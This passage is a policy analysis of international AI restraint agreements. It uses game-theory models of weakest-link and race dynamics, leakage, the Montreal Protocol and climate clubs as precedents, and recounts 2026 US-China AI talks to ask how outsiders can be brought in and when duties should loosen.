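Now suppose everyone is only as safe as the least careful capable developer. Each of the ten developers gets 20 if all ten restrain themselves, and nothing if any one does not. A developer that restrains itself still gives up 7.

Economists call this a weakest-link problem. Their usual example is an island where each landowner builds a stretch of sea wall and the lowest stretch determines whether everyone floods. With all ten developers in the agreement, each gets 13, and one that left would get 0, so nobody wants to leave. But if a single developer stays out, the other nine each lose 7 and gain nothing. They would do better to abandon restraint too, so having no restraint is also stable.

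The difficulty is that each developer needs confidence that the others will restrain themselves too. A developer should restrain itself if it thinks the probability that all nine others will do so is above 35%, since 0.35 × 20 = 7. If the nine decide independently, each has to be about 89% likely to restrain itself for the joint probability to reach 35%. With only three developers, each of the other two would need to be only about 59% likely to do so.

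According to *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (2025), a participant's best reply in a weakest-link game is to match the lowest effort among the others. If every developer could publicly bind itself to do that, none would need to trust the rest. Standard theory predicts that participants will reach the best outcome if they can form a common institution. Caparrós, Blanco and Finus (2025) tested this prediction experimentally in *Institution formation in weakest-link games*, and the participants did not reach that outcome.

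Differences between the players are another obstacle. Caparrós and Finus, in *Public good agreements under the weakest-link technology*, found that equal players do not need a formal agreement, while unequal players need one but cannot sustain it unless some pay others to take part. An AI developer with little to lose from a disaster, or a lot to gain from catching up, might have to be paid to join.

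### Which picture fits which danger

Misuse of an openly released model is close to the weakest-link case, since one release is enough to spread a dangerous ability. If nine of ten developers hold back and the tenth releases such a model, the restraint of the nine may have delayed that release or kept more convenient versions off the market, but it would bring much less than nine-tenths of the benefit.

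Loss of control is harder to classify. Suppose each developer that races has an independent 3% chance of losing control of a system and causing a catastrophe. If ten developers race, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 26%. If four of them hold back, it falls to 17%. Each developer that holds back helps everyone, as in Barrett's model, so a partial agreement is well worth having.

That calculation depends on the 3%. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, think that anyone who builds superintelligence (AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks) with methods like today's will probably lose control of it. If so, one holdout is enough to cause disaster, and partial restraint only delays it. They estimate a delay of about six months if the United States pauses alone, and probably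 a couple of years if China joins but nobody enforces the agreement elsewhere. These are rough judgements based on how far behind the next developers are.

Neither worked example covers the fear that a rival will become dominant. In both, an outsider fails to help the members but doesn't otherwise hurt them. A government that fears domination, however, sees an outsider's progress as a harm in itself. Restraining itself would add to that harm, so it may refuse even if its restraint would make everyone safer from accidents. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that winning the race would let the winner completely dominate the losers. If Washington and Beijing came to share that doubt, staying behind for a while would look less dangerous to both.

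### Leakage

Leakage occurs when members' restraint drives customers, researchers and investment to outsiders. It makes membership more expensive and being an outsider more attractive.

Suppose each outsider in the ten-developer example takes business worth 0.5 from each member. With four members and six outsiders, each member loses 3, which turns its gain of 1 into a loss of 2, and the agreement collapses. Five members would each get 10 − 7 − 2.5 = 0.5, so five becomes the smallest group that can hold, while each outsider gets 12.5. If only four developers are willing to consider restraint, no agreement forms.

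Leakage can also shorten the delay that restraint produces, because the researchers and money that move to an outsider speed up the outsider's work. In that case *d*, the share of a slowdown that passes to outsiders, is negative. At *d* = −0.25, members with a five-month lead could delay the frontier by only four months.

Nobody has measured leakage from an AI agreement, because no agreement has yet imposed a slowdown. A small example of a customer moving to an outside developer is Hugging Face, which switched to a Chinese model after American models refused to help it deal with a break-in. But outsiders can serve only so many customers. Moonshot had to turn away new subscribers after it announced Kimi K3, and a shortage of chips would limit how many customers any Chinese company could take from a slower American one.

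### The race model

The best-known model of AI competition includes no agreement, so it shows the pressure an agreement would have to withstand. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random ability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest ability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

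A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's ability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *se*, so the team gains ε*se*/μ. But it adds ε to the risk in the 1/*n* of cases in which it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/*n*. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = μ/(*en*). If that figure exceeds 1, teams choose full safety. Otherwise, safety falls as the number of teams (*n*) or the enmity between them (*e*) rises.

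The next table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas with μ = 2 and *e* = 1.

| Teams | Risk if no team knows any ability | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if all abilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 10 | 80% | 82% | 82% |

Going from two teams to ten greatly increases the danger. So does knowing where the teams stand in the race, at least when there are few of them, because a leader that knows its rival is close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. Lower enmity between teams (*e*) greatly reduces the danger. If *e* falls to 0.5, the risk with five teams that don't know where they stand drops from 60% to 20%.

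As an exception to the result on numbers, extra teams can make the race safer if ability matters much more than risk-taking and teams know only their own ability. With μ = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five. Only weak teams take risks in that setting, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, which would reduce the number of teams, *n*. A restraint agreement might have a similar effect if its members stopped cutting safety to compete with each other, but they would still compete with every developer outside the agreement. The model assumes that one team wins everything and that each team sets its safety level once, but AI developers release new models every few weeks and can change their precautions each time.

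### What the models of 2025 and 2026 add

In recent models, restraint can be in a country's own interest. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating and that well-informed states would race only if they believed others would. This is again the weakest-link structure, in which verification gives states confidence that others are holding back.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states, one ahead of the other. Each either pauses or races, and a state that races accepts a 15% risk of catastrophe. The outcome depends on how bad the states think a catastrophe would be, how far ahead the leader is and how much the winner gains. Under some conditions both pause, and under others both race. Under a third set, either result is stable, and which one occurs depends on trust. Under a fourth, the leader pauses while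 the laggard races.

The last of these is a one-sided restraint regime that neither state wants to change. The leader fears catastrophe and expects to stay ahead even at a slower pace, while the laggard fears catastrophe less and sees a chance to overtake. This plausibly describes an American slowdown that China ignores, though the slowdown would last only as long as the American lead looked safe. Roussel and colleagues argue that concern about catastrophe is rising and that joint pauses are becoming more likely. Their evidence comes mostly from surveys and open letters, which are a weak guide to what governments will accept. Two of the paper's seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

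In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the economists Fudenberg and Koh ask when two profit-seeking firms would pace themselves without a government. In their model, safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed. Disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm's capability exceeds what safety research can handle, and a disaster ends both firms' profits. Each firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's, which is a form of leakage.

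Two equally advanced firms that start at the safety limit do at least as well by pacing as by racing forever if the effective risk of disaster is at least (1 − *g*)(α − β). This threshold is 5% a year if racing together would raise their profits by 10% a year (α − β) and safety research moves at half their top speed (*g*). When the risk is low, only racing can sustain itself. When it is intermediate, both racing and pacing can, and the firms may end up with either. When it is high, racing can no longer sustain itself.

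In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, the leading firm pauses until safety research or its rival catches up, while the firm behind races to close the gap. If only the frontier creates danger, the second firm does no harm by racing. Once it catches up, it has its own reason to slow down, since a disaster would end its profits too. An outsider several months behind therefore need not undermine an agreement on frontier dangers. The strategy does not help against an open release that makes an older capability available to criminals.

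They also find that pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a time, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing more about rivals makes a race more dangerous. The two results are compatible because each team in Armstrong and colleagues' older model decides only once, so news of a close rival can only frighten it. In the newer model, firms watch each other and respond, so each knows it is less likely to gain from secretly racing ahead. Developers in a continuing agreement are closer to the newer model, which favours openness about internal models.

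*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that learns from the leader. The follower learns less as the gap narrows, so it takes 12 months to catch a leader that stops with a six-month lead. This matches an average *d* of 0.5 in the simple formula for delay. Gan took the 12 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and fitted the rate of learning to it, so the match isn't independent evidence for that value.

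His simulations show why a partial agreement can backfire. A monthly ceiling on risk made the leading country's own AI safer but increased the danger to the world while the follower raced. The ceiling slowed the leader late in the process, when the follower could catch up at a dangerously high level of capability. Other forms of restraint did well. A 12-month pause by the leader alone reduced the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 29%, compared with 27% for a joint pause.

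Those figures assume that the danger from both countries ends when the first one completes the transition to AI that surpasses top human experts, perhaps because it can then defend everyone. If each country's AI instead remains dangerous until that country completes the transition itself, the chance of catastrophe with a joint 24-month pause rises from 7% to 79%. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth, and the difference matters more than any detail of the agreement.

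### What the theory implies for design

Governments can make cooperation easier by reducing the number of independent players. Suppose five of the ten developers in Barrett's example are American and five are Chinese, and each government can bind its own five by law. If only the American developers restrain themselves, each of them gets 10 − 7 = 3, compared with zero if nobody does. If the Chinese developers also restrain themselves, each of them gets 13, compared with 10 if they don't. Both governments would therefore choose restraint whatever the other did. This works as long as each government controls at least four developers and neither fears domination by the other, though the second condition is demanding.

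Barrett warns against applying his theory to firms without adjustment, because courts can enforce a lawful contract between companies but cannot force a sovereign state to join a treaty. The theory therefore applies better to relations between the United States and China than to those between Anthropic and Meta.

An agreement's terms should also depend on the danger it addresses. A few large developers can usefully agree on safer training if each one's precautions reduce the overall risk of losing control of AI. But an agreement never to publish models with dangerous biological abilities needs nearly every developer that could build such a model to join. Its members would be sensible to insist that their duties begin only when enough others have joined.

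Negotiators sometimes do better with a smaller group. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* recommends climate talks among the twenty or so largest emitters, and finds that emissions would fall even if the talks split into two or three rival treaties. Separate American and Chinese agreements could likewise reduce the risk of accidents, though they would do less to prevent misuse if either allowed dangerous releases.

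Short agreements can also encourage countries to join. In one of Harstad's models, a coalition that is missing an expected member signs only a short agreement, hoping to include it next time. Members invest less in clean technology while they wait for the next negotiation, which hurts the absent country too and makes staying out less attractive. Members of an AI agreement might similarly cut spending on shared safety research, but this would put pressure on an outsider only if it cared about that research.

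*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that agreements also last longer if the first member to break away gains little. Members could keep that gain small by staying ready to resume development quickly. Penalties and rewards can change members' incentives more directly, although Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, find that even trade measures at best turn the problem into a coordination problem.

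### Where the assumptions fail

Real developers are unequal. If one developer's restraint were worth 8 to everyone instead of 2, it would gain by holding back even if nobody else did, because it would give up only 7. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) note that great powers may be such a "privileged group", with enough at stake to provide some safety for everyone in their own interest. They add that powers acting separately may still provoke each other into racing. Inequality can also discourage restraint, since a developer far behind has less to lose from a slower frontier and may gain more by ignoring an agreement.

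Nobody knows the payoffs either. If one of the four members in the first example believed that it would lose 9 instead of 7 through restraint, it would expect to be worse off overall and leave, and the agreement would collapse. Companies also have reason to exaggerate what they would lose, to get easier terms. But uncertainty sometimes helps. Roussel and colleagues found that states are more willing to pause when they are unsure who could win, or whether superintelligence is possible.

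The models also assume a fixed number of players, but the number of capable AI developers grows as chips become more plentiful and training becomes more efficient. An eleventh developer would make little difference to Barrett's agreement of four, whose members would still get 1 each while the newcomer got 8 from outside. In the weakest-link case, the newcomer would undo an agreement that all ten original developers had signed, and they might not learn that the newcomer existed until it released a model.

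## How can outsiders be brought in?

An outsider joins a restraint agreement when it expects to do better inside than outside. Members can reward those that join, penalise those that stay out, ask less of newcomers at first, or accept rules that an outsider already follows. Governments used all these methods in the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and every country eventually joined. An AI agreement would be harder to widen, because what outsiders most want from its members, such as advanced chips, would also help them build the systems that members are holding back.

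### How each tool changes the choice

In the earlier example of ten developers, each one that restrains itself loses 7 and gives each of the ten, including itself, a benefit of 2. Joining therefore leaves a developer 5 worse off than staying out, and the agreement stops at four members. Now suppose each member also withholds trade worth 1 from each outsider, without losing anything itself.

| Members so far | An outsider gets | By joining, it would get | Does it join? |
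|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 3 | No |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | It has no preference |
| 6 | 6 | 7 | Yes |
| 9 | 9 | 13 | Yes |

The penalty for staying outside grows with the number of members. A group of four is too small to attract another developer, but once it has six members it can attract a seventh, and the rest then follow. Members also have a reason to stay, since a developer that left a group of ten would save 5 but lose trade worth 9.

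Under a minimum-participation clause, the agreement takes effect only once a set number of parties, or certain named parties, have joined. If the ten developers set the number at seven, each can sign early without the risk of holding back almost alone. Once seven have signed, the other three gain by joining too.

Without the trade penalty, requiring all ten to sign could work only if they believed that one refusal would leave everyone with nothing. They wouldn't believe it, because nine signatories would each gain 11 by going ahead without the tenth. If members do hold to the requirement, they give every necessary party a veto. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which 44 named countries must all ratify, opened for signature in 1996 and is still not in force.

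An AI agreement could take effect once its members hold a set share of computing power, instead of naming the countries that must join. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites a UN scientific panel's estimate that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. By that estimate, the United States could meet a two-thirds threshold by itself, and the agreement would need China to take effect only if the threshold were above about 85%.

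Members can also pay outsiders to join. If a fifth developer joins a group of four, the four gain 8 in total and the newcomer loses 5. The four could each pay 1.25 to cover that loss and still come out ahead. But the group of five is still unstable, because one of the original members could leave, stop paying and get 8 instead of 1.75. Payments therefore work best when combined with a penalty for leaving.

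Lighter duties at first make it easier for outsiders to join. A newcomer that accepts half the usual restraint loses 3.5 by doing so but gains 1, as everyone else does, so joining leaves it 2.5 worse off. With the trade penalty, a group of four could then attract all the others. The members would still have to get the newcomers to accept full duties later, when the members have less left to offer.

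Finally, members can recognise an outsider's own rules as equivalent to theirs. This helps when a government accepts most of an agreement's contents but will not sign a rival's document. It doesn't reduce what the outsider gives up by restraining itself, and it achieves little if the outsider's rules lack the agreement's most important duty. For example, American regulators could accept the results of safety tests under the Chinese commitments, but those commitments contain no stopping rule.

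### The Montreal Protocol

In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Economic Community signed a protocol in Montreal to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators, air conditioners and aerosol sprays. They agreed to freeze their consumption of the main CFCs and then halve it over about a decade. The protocol would take effect only after at least eleven parties, accounting for two-thirds of 1986 world consumption, had ratified it. It took effect on 1 January 1989.

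The signatories also agreed to limit trade with countries that stayed out. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting CFCs to them in 1993. They were also to restrict imports of products containing CFCs, which threatened any country that hoped to sell refrigerators or cars abroad. Each new member made staying out more costly, as in the ten-developer example. A non-member could avoid the restrictions if the members found that it fully complied with the limits and had supplied data to show it.

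The Montreal Protocol let developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of ozone-depleting chemicals per person a year meet each deadline ten years late. This did not persuade China and India to join, because few people there owned a refrigerator yet and many soon would. In London in 1990, the members set up a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs of switching to substitutes. The fund began with $160 million for three years, and the richer members promised another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. By 2009 the protocol had become one of the first treaties that every country had ratified.

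The case shows that a treaty can bring in large, reluctant outsiders within a few years, but the conditions were unusually good. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the limits would cost the United States about $21 billion in the long run and bring more than $3.5 trillion in benefits, mostly from fewer skin cancer deaths. It also estimated that the country would have gained well over $1 trillion even if it had acted alone. The chemical industry could make substitutes for CFCs, so people did not have to give up refrigerators.

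AI developers have no such substitute. A company that holds back its next model loses the useful abilities together with the dangerous ones. Compliance would also be harder to check. Scientists can measure CFCs in the air, which is how they discovered in 2018 that someone was making a banned one again, but there is no comparable way to detect a secret training run.

### Climate clubs and the size of the penalty

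*Climate Clubs* (2015), by the Yale economist William Nordhaus, estimates how large a trade penalty would have to be to get countries to join a climate agreement. Members of its hypothetical club keep the price of emitting carbon dioxide at or above an agreed target and put the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. Nordhaus divided the world into 15 regions, each of which joins only if it benefits, and tested target prices from $12.50 to $100 a ton and tariffs from 0 to 10%.

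Without a tariff, no club was stable. At a carbon price of $25 or less, a tariff of about 2% was enough for full or nearly full participation. At $50, the club needed a tariff of about 5% to achieve more than 90% of the possible gains. At $100, tariffs in this range could not hold a large club together. A small penalty can therefore get almost everyone to accept modest restraint, but it can't keep a large group together when restraint is expensive.

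Nordhaus proposed a tariff on all imports because a tariff on their carbon content alone would have been too small to change a country's decision. By the same reasoning, an AI agreement could penalise an outsider through trade unrelated to AI. However, his model leaves out retaliation, and he acknowledged that governments would have to amend international trade law to permit such a club.

Those gaps matter a good deal for China, which has retaliated in earlier trade disputes. The United States has also charged tariffs above Nordhaus's range on many Chinese goods for years, for reasons unrelated to AI. Tariffs that apply whether or not China joins give it no reason to join. Washington would have to offer to remove some of them, and it may prefer to trade their removal for something else.

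### What an AI agreement could offer or withhold

A reward for membership works only if members can keep outsiders from enjoying it. A lower risk of catastrophe can't be such a reward, because everyone benefits from it.

| Benefit | Why an outsider might want it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Chinese developers are short of computing power | They speed up the outsider's own progress |
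| Access to closed models | Defenders can find flaws before attackers do | Users may distil or misuse the models |
| Safety research | It makes the outsider's models safer | Members also lose by withholding it |
| Markets | Developers need customers | Published weights cross borders freely |
| Money or a share of the profits | Poorer countries want AI capacity of their own | Leading developers care more about their position |

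Chips are the strongest inducement for China and the most dangerous one, because a developer can use them to train a larger model whether or not it keeps its promises. A fund that helped a country replace CFCs didn't also help it make more of them. Members could instead rent out computing power in data centres they control, and cut it off if the tenant broke the agreement. But China might reasonably dislike depending on an arrangement that the United States could end at any time.

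Access to models for defence looks more promising. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos Preview model from the public but let about 40 organisations use it under a programme called Project Glasswing. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) reports that by June the programme covered about 150 organisations, including NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, in infrastructure across more than 15 countries. Members of a restraint agreement could promise one another such early access. It would be most useful to countries without a frontier developer, which otherwise have to wait for open models to catch up and would get them at the same time as attackers.

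Safety research makes a poor bargaining tool. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) recommends that both countries publish their latest work on aligning and controlling AI. The think tank argues that America could benefit from publishing even if China doesn't reciprocate, because Chinese developers might use the research to make their models, including the open ones, less likely to escape control. Members that share such work with everyone give outsiders no extra reason to join, but they reduce the danger from those that stay out.

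Money matters more to countries that have no leading developer. In July 2026 all 193 UN member states met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Tanner and colleagues note that in the consultations beforehand, governments were the only group that put building up countries' AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. A fund for data centres, training and public services could therefore persuade many of these countries to join. Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, considers a club of democracies too narrow and favours widening it through the UN.

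China and the United States already offer such benefits without asking for restraint in return. Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement in July to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization, which Beijing describes as a platform for cooperation on innovation. The American-led Pax Silica, a partnership to secure supplies of chips and minerals, grew to 24 signatories in June. If these countries were later asked to accept limits under a restraint agreement, they could compare its terms with those of two groups that require much less.

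Scher and colleagues avoid part of this problem by proposing a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would halt dangerous advances but let everyone keep using current AI that is safe. That should make membership tolerable for countries that only use AI. The proposal offers less to a company like Moonshot, whose investors are paying for the next model.

### Why Beijing has allowed open releases

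Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks some observers read too much into one line of a speech by Xi Jinping when they concluded that China had settled on open-weight models whatever the risk. Xi was opening the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, and said "we must" encourage open source and openness. His next point was to "strengthen risk awareness, and ensure security and controllability", and he ended by calling for better measures against loss of control. The phrase about openness also goes back to a 2017 development plan, which officials wrote before large language models existed.

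Webster is certain that Beijing could stop a Chinese company from releasing a model's weights, through the law or by other means, so he infers that officials did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. The releases benefit China by putting Chinese technology into products around the world and undercutting American competitors' expensive models, and they may win goodwill and customers for Chinese cloud companies. They also help start-ups attract investors and staff. American export controls leave these companies short of chips, so they struggle to serve many users while training their next model, and publishing the weights lets other companies run the models for users.

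Webster doubts the common prediction among foreign commentators that the Communist Party will turn against open models because dissidents could use them. People in China have to pass several layers of identity checks to reach a large audience online, the models have some political limits trained into them, and the strongest ones need hardware worth millions of dollars. Officials are probably confident that they could trace any serious attempt to use the models to organise opposition.

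He thinks a cyber threat to Chinese interests is much more likely to prompt a change of policy. British and American testers found Kimi K3 well behind the leading models at attacking computer systems, so Chinese officials may have seen little to fear so far. Mark Witzke, a researcher at the University of California San Diego whom Shen (2026) interviewed for the South China Morning Post, expects their view to change as open models approach Mythos's abilities. China might then decide, as America did, that such models are too dangerous to release, "especially in open form".

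Webster's inference from Beijing's inaction is plausible but not certain. Ministries may have disagreed, or nobody may have assessed the models carefully before their release. Either way, China's position seems to depend more on evidence about risk, which members of an agreement can supply, than on a principle of openness. A joint test showing that a Chinese model could break into Chinese power stations would probably persuade Beijing more than an American complaint about K3. More chips might also weaken one commercial reason for publishing weights, but they would also speed up Chinese progress.

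### How a slowdown looks from China

In June 2026, Anthropic called for a coordinated way to pause, and Fudan University in Shanghai was sceptical. It pointed out that the company had filed confidentially to sell shares three days earlier, at a valuation close to $1 trillion, and released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 five days after the call. It argued that an industry-wide pause would make it harder for new companies to enter the market and would protect Anthropic's position. The university also doubted that anyone could verify a pause, since companies can train models inside private data centres, and thought that thousands of start-ups, academic groups and open-source developers would remain outside any agreement.

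The suspicion about motives is reasonable, but it isn't evidence about whether a pause would help China. The last argument is too sweeping, because few of those thousands of groups can afford to train a frontier model. An agreement with few members could therefore cover most of the immediate danger, though it would need more members as training became cheaper.

Chinese state television set out two conditions for talks around the start of September. It wanted the two sides to distinguish real security threats from ordinary technological competition, and America to show, through published rules and outside audits, that its rules are equally effective against its own companies. The Center for American Progress thinks America has mostly met the second condition, since several state attorneys general are investigating OpenAI and an Illinois law will require independent audits. That is generous,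 because the Illinois audits do not begin until January 2028 and the federal framework for testing new models is still secret.

The same framework exempts Chinese open-weight models, so they face fewer restrictions in the United States than American ones. The US government could more easily ask China for limits if it could show Chinese officials the rules it applies at home.

China would be reluctant to accept Amodei's terms. In his September essay he wrote that American companies should slow down only as far as their lead over authoritarian regimes allows, and he wants to keep restricting China's access to chips. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, accuses him of inflaming relations with the country whose cooperation America most needs. Amodei's fear of an authoritarian lead deserves to be taken seriously. But if China matched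 an American slowdown while the chip controls stayed in place, it would be agreeing to remain second, and would want something substantial in return.

### The talks of September and November 2026

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He was preparing to lead the American side in AI talks before Xi's state visit later that month. Before the talks, Washington suggested that companies in both countries police themselves and share information to prevent AI-driven cyberattacks.

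After Xi's visit, the American government announced a continuing dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The White House included the incident channel in a written fact sheet, which Amodei later linked to with approval. The fact sheet is one government's account of the visit, not a treaty, but it publicly commits the White House to a specific step. The Center for American Progress had asked for such a channel, along with an agreed definition of a real security threat, regular meetings on pacing, and a joint statement by the presidents on loss of control.

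Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said afterwards they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", a phrase Xi had used in Shanghai in July. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed to involve humans in every military decision made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

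The leaders' remarks therefore went further than anything their governments wrote down, but even the remarks included no limit on training or releasing a model. The incident channel is still useful because a government that hears quickly about a rival's accident is less likely to mistake it for an attack, and regular reports could give both sides evidence that changes minds. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes, as the next step, a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, which would not depend on trust. The Washington think tank IFP recommends using the dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid gains in AI capability and to prepare verification methods before anyone needs them.

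### How far an agreement with China could go

Amodei's essays and interviews contain judgements on agreements of very different depth, from a ban on one use of AI to a complete halt.

| Agreement | Amodei's view | What it would ask of China |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on using AI to make biological weapons | Probably achievable | To give up something it has little reason to want |
| Channel for reporting incidents | Welcome | To tell a rival about its failures |
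| Coordinated pacing | Worth attempting, as far as verification allows | To slow its best developers and let others check |
| Full pause | Worth considering if other major powers join, but unlikely to last | To stop training stronger models |

He expressed his confidence about biological weapons in a CBS News interview that Shultz quotes, saying that "even the Chinese don't want that". A pathogen could spread to the country that released it, so both governments gain from a ban regardless of which is ahead in AI. The agreement would still be difficult to carry out because the two governments would have to agree on a test that separates dangerous biological knowledge from ordinary medicine.

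Coordinated pacing is much harder because it affects the balance of power. Each government would have to believe that the other's slowdown was real, and could lose the lead if it was wrong. Amodei's remarks on a full pause differ somewhat in tone. He rejected one in his November essay, but EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026) reports that he thinks a temporary halt is worth considering if other major countries take part, though he prefers measures such as national regulation, chip controls and limits on distillation.

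The narrow agreements could make the deeper ones easier to reach, since inspectors who learn to check biological safeguards in both countries could later check training runs. But governments might also sign the easy agreements and stop there. The incident channel requires little of either side, so its existence is weak evidence that they would accept an agreement that required much more.

### Domestic holdouts and newcomers

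A government does not need to persuade companies within its own borders, because it can legislate. But the main American framework is still formally voluntary. Under an executive order of 2 June 2026, developers can give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before its release, and the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing. The Center for American Progress still describes the framework as licensing in practice, which means that a company refusing to take part would risk angering the government more than breaking the law.

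That same month, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* set out Anthropic's proposal for mandatory testing. As Ryan describes it, the law would apply to every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power and cover four risks: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three.

A threshold of this kind also covers newcomers that nobody thought to include in an agreement. A start-up comes under the law as soon as its training run is large enough, even if no regulator has heard of it. But the threshold becomes less effective as training becomes more efficient. If the computation needed for a given capability falls sixfold in a year, a model that would have needed three times the threshold to train needs only half of it a year later. Lawmakers would have to lower the threshold regularly or add tests of what a model can do.

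National laws can also reach some foreign outsiders. The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that offers a model on the European market, wherever it trained the model. A Chinese developer that wants European customers has to comply, though the law has little power over one that publishes its weights and seeks no business in Europe.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues for starting with domestic regulation and extending it internationally later. A domestic slowdown would also slow Chinese companies that learn from American models, and America could show China a working system. The risk is that a government slows its own companies and then fails to widen the agreement before they lose their lead.

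### Does wider membership mean weaker duties?

Negotiators who want everyone to join often have to lower their demands until the least willing party agrees. Under the Paris Agreement, each country sets its own target, much as each Seoul signatory chooses its own risk thresholds. An agreement that included Moonshot, Meta and the Chinese government might require so little that it would hardly slow anyone down.

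Weaker duties can be worth accepting if many more developers take them on. In the ten-developer example, four members with full duties produce a total gain of 52. If all ten accept half-strength duties, and costs and benefits both fall by half, the total is 65. The wider agreement produces a larger gain as long as its duties are more than 40% as strong as the original ones. The total rises to 91 if the four members keep full duties and the other six developers accept half-strength ones.

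This arithmetic applies when each developer's restraint reduces the danger a little. It doesn't apply to the open release of a model that helps people make biological weapons, because ten developers promising to think carefully before publishing would achieve very little. Negotiators should make an agreement on that danger acceptable by keeping its subject narrow, not by weakening the duty.

Political scientists disagree about how general the conflict between breadth and depth is. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998), in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, argued that a small group of willing states can achieve deeper cooperation if it agrees on strict terms first and admits others gradually. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, found that the conflict largely disappears if some members can accept stricter duties than others.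 The Montreal Protocol used both approaches, starting with a fairly small group and giving developing countries later deadlines.

The Montreal Protocol also became stricter as more countries joined. The original members had promised only to halve their use of the main CFCs. In 1990 members agreed to end it by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date up to 1996 for richer countries. The treaty made this easier by letting a two-thirds majority, subject to further voting conditions, tighten existing limits for every member without a new round of ratification. An AI agreement could include a similar rule, although China and the United States would probably each insist on a veto.

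The cost of compliance may matter more than the voting rule. Substitutes for CFCs became cheaper and better after 1987, so members could accept stricter limits without much sacrifice. More capable AI will probably become more valuable each year to the companies that build it, which would make stricter limits harder to accept over time. Members who admit outsiders on easy terms should therefore write the stricter stages and their dates into the first agreement, while they would still lose comparatively little by giving up the next model.

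## Should members' obligations loosen when an outsider moves ahead?

Members' obligations should loosen somewhat when an outsider moves ahead, because developers will hesitate to join an agreement that could keep them behind a rival. But members should loosen only the limit that the outsider has passed, by an amount they set in advance, and they should keep their safety tests. Otherwise the least careful developer would determine everyone's limits. The leading AI companies already have vaguer clauses of this kind in their safety policies, and governments have tried several versions in arms control since 1930.

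### Three kinds of conditional duty

A conditional obligation is a duty that applies, tightens or loosens depending on what others do. Some duties start only if others join, as under the Montreal Protocol's minimum-participation clause. Such a clause does not adjust members' duties if an outsider moves ahead after the agreement has taken effect.

Under an escalator clause, members accept a limit immediately but may exceed it if a non-member does, ideally by a set amount. The rest of the agreement stays in force.

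When an outsider makes a small advance, a member whose only option is to withdraw must either accept the advance or end its own restraint completely. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which prohibits nuclear tests everywhere except underground, lets a country leave on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. An American and British draft from 1962 had named tests by a non-member as one of the grounds for leaving. The final wording also covers such tests, but it offers no response short of withdrawal.

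### The clauses in the companies' own policies

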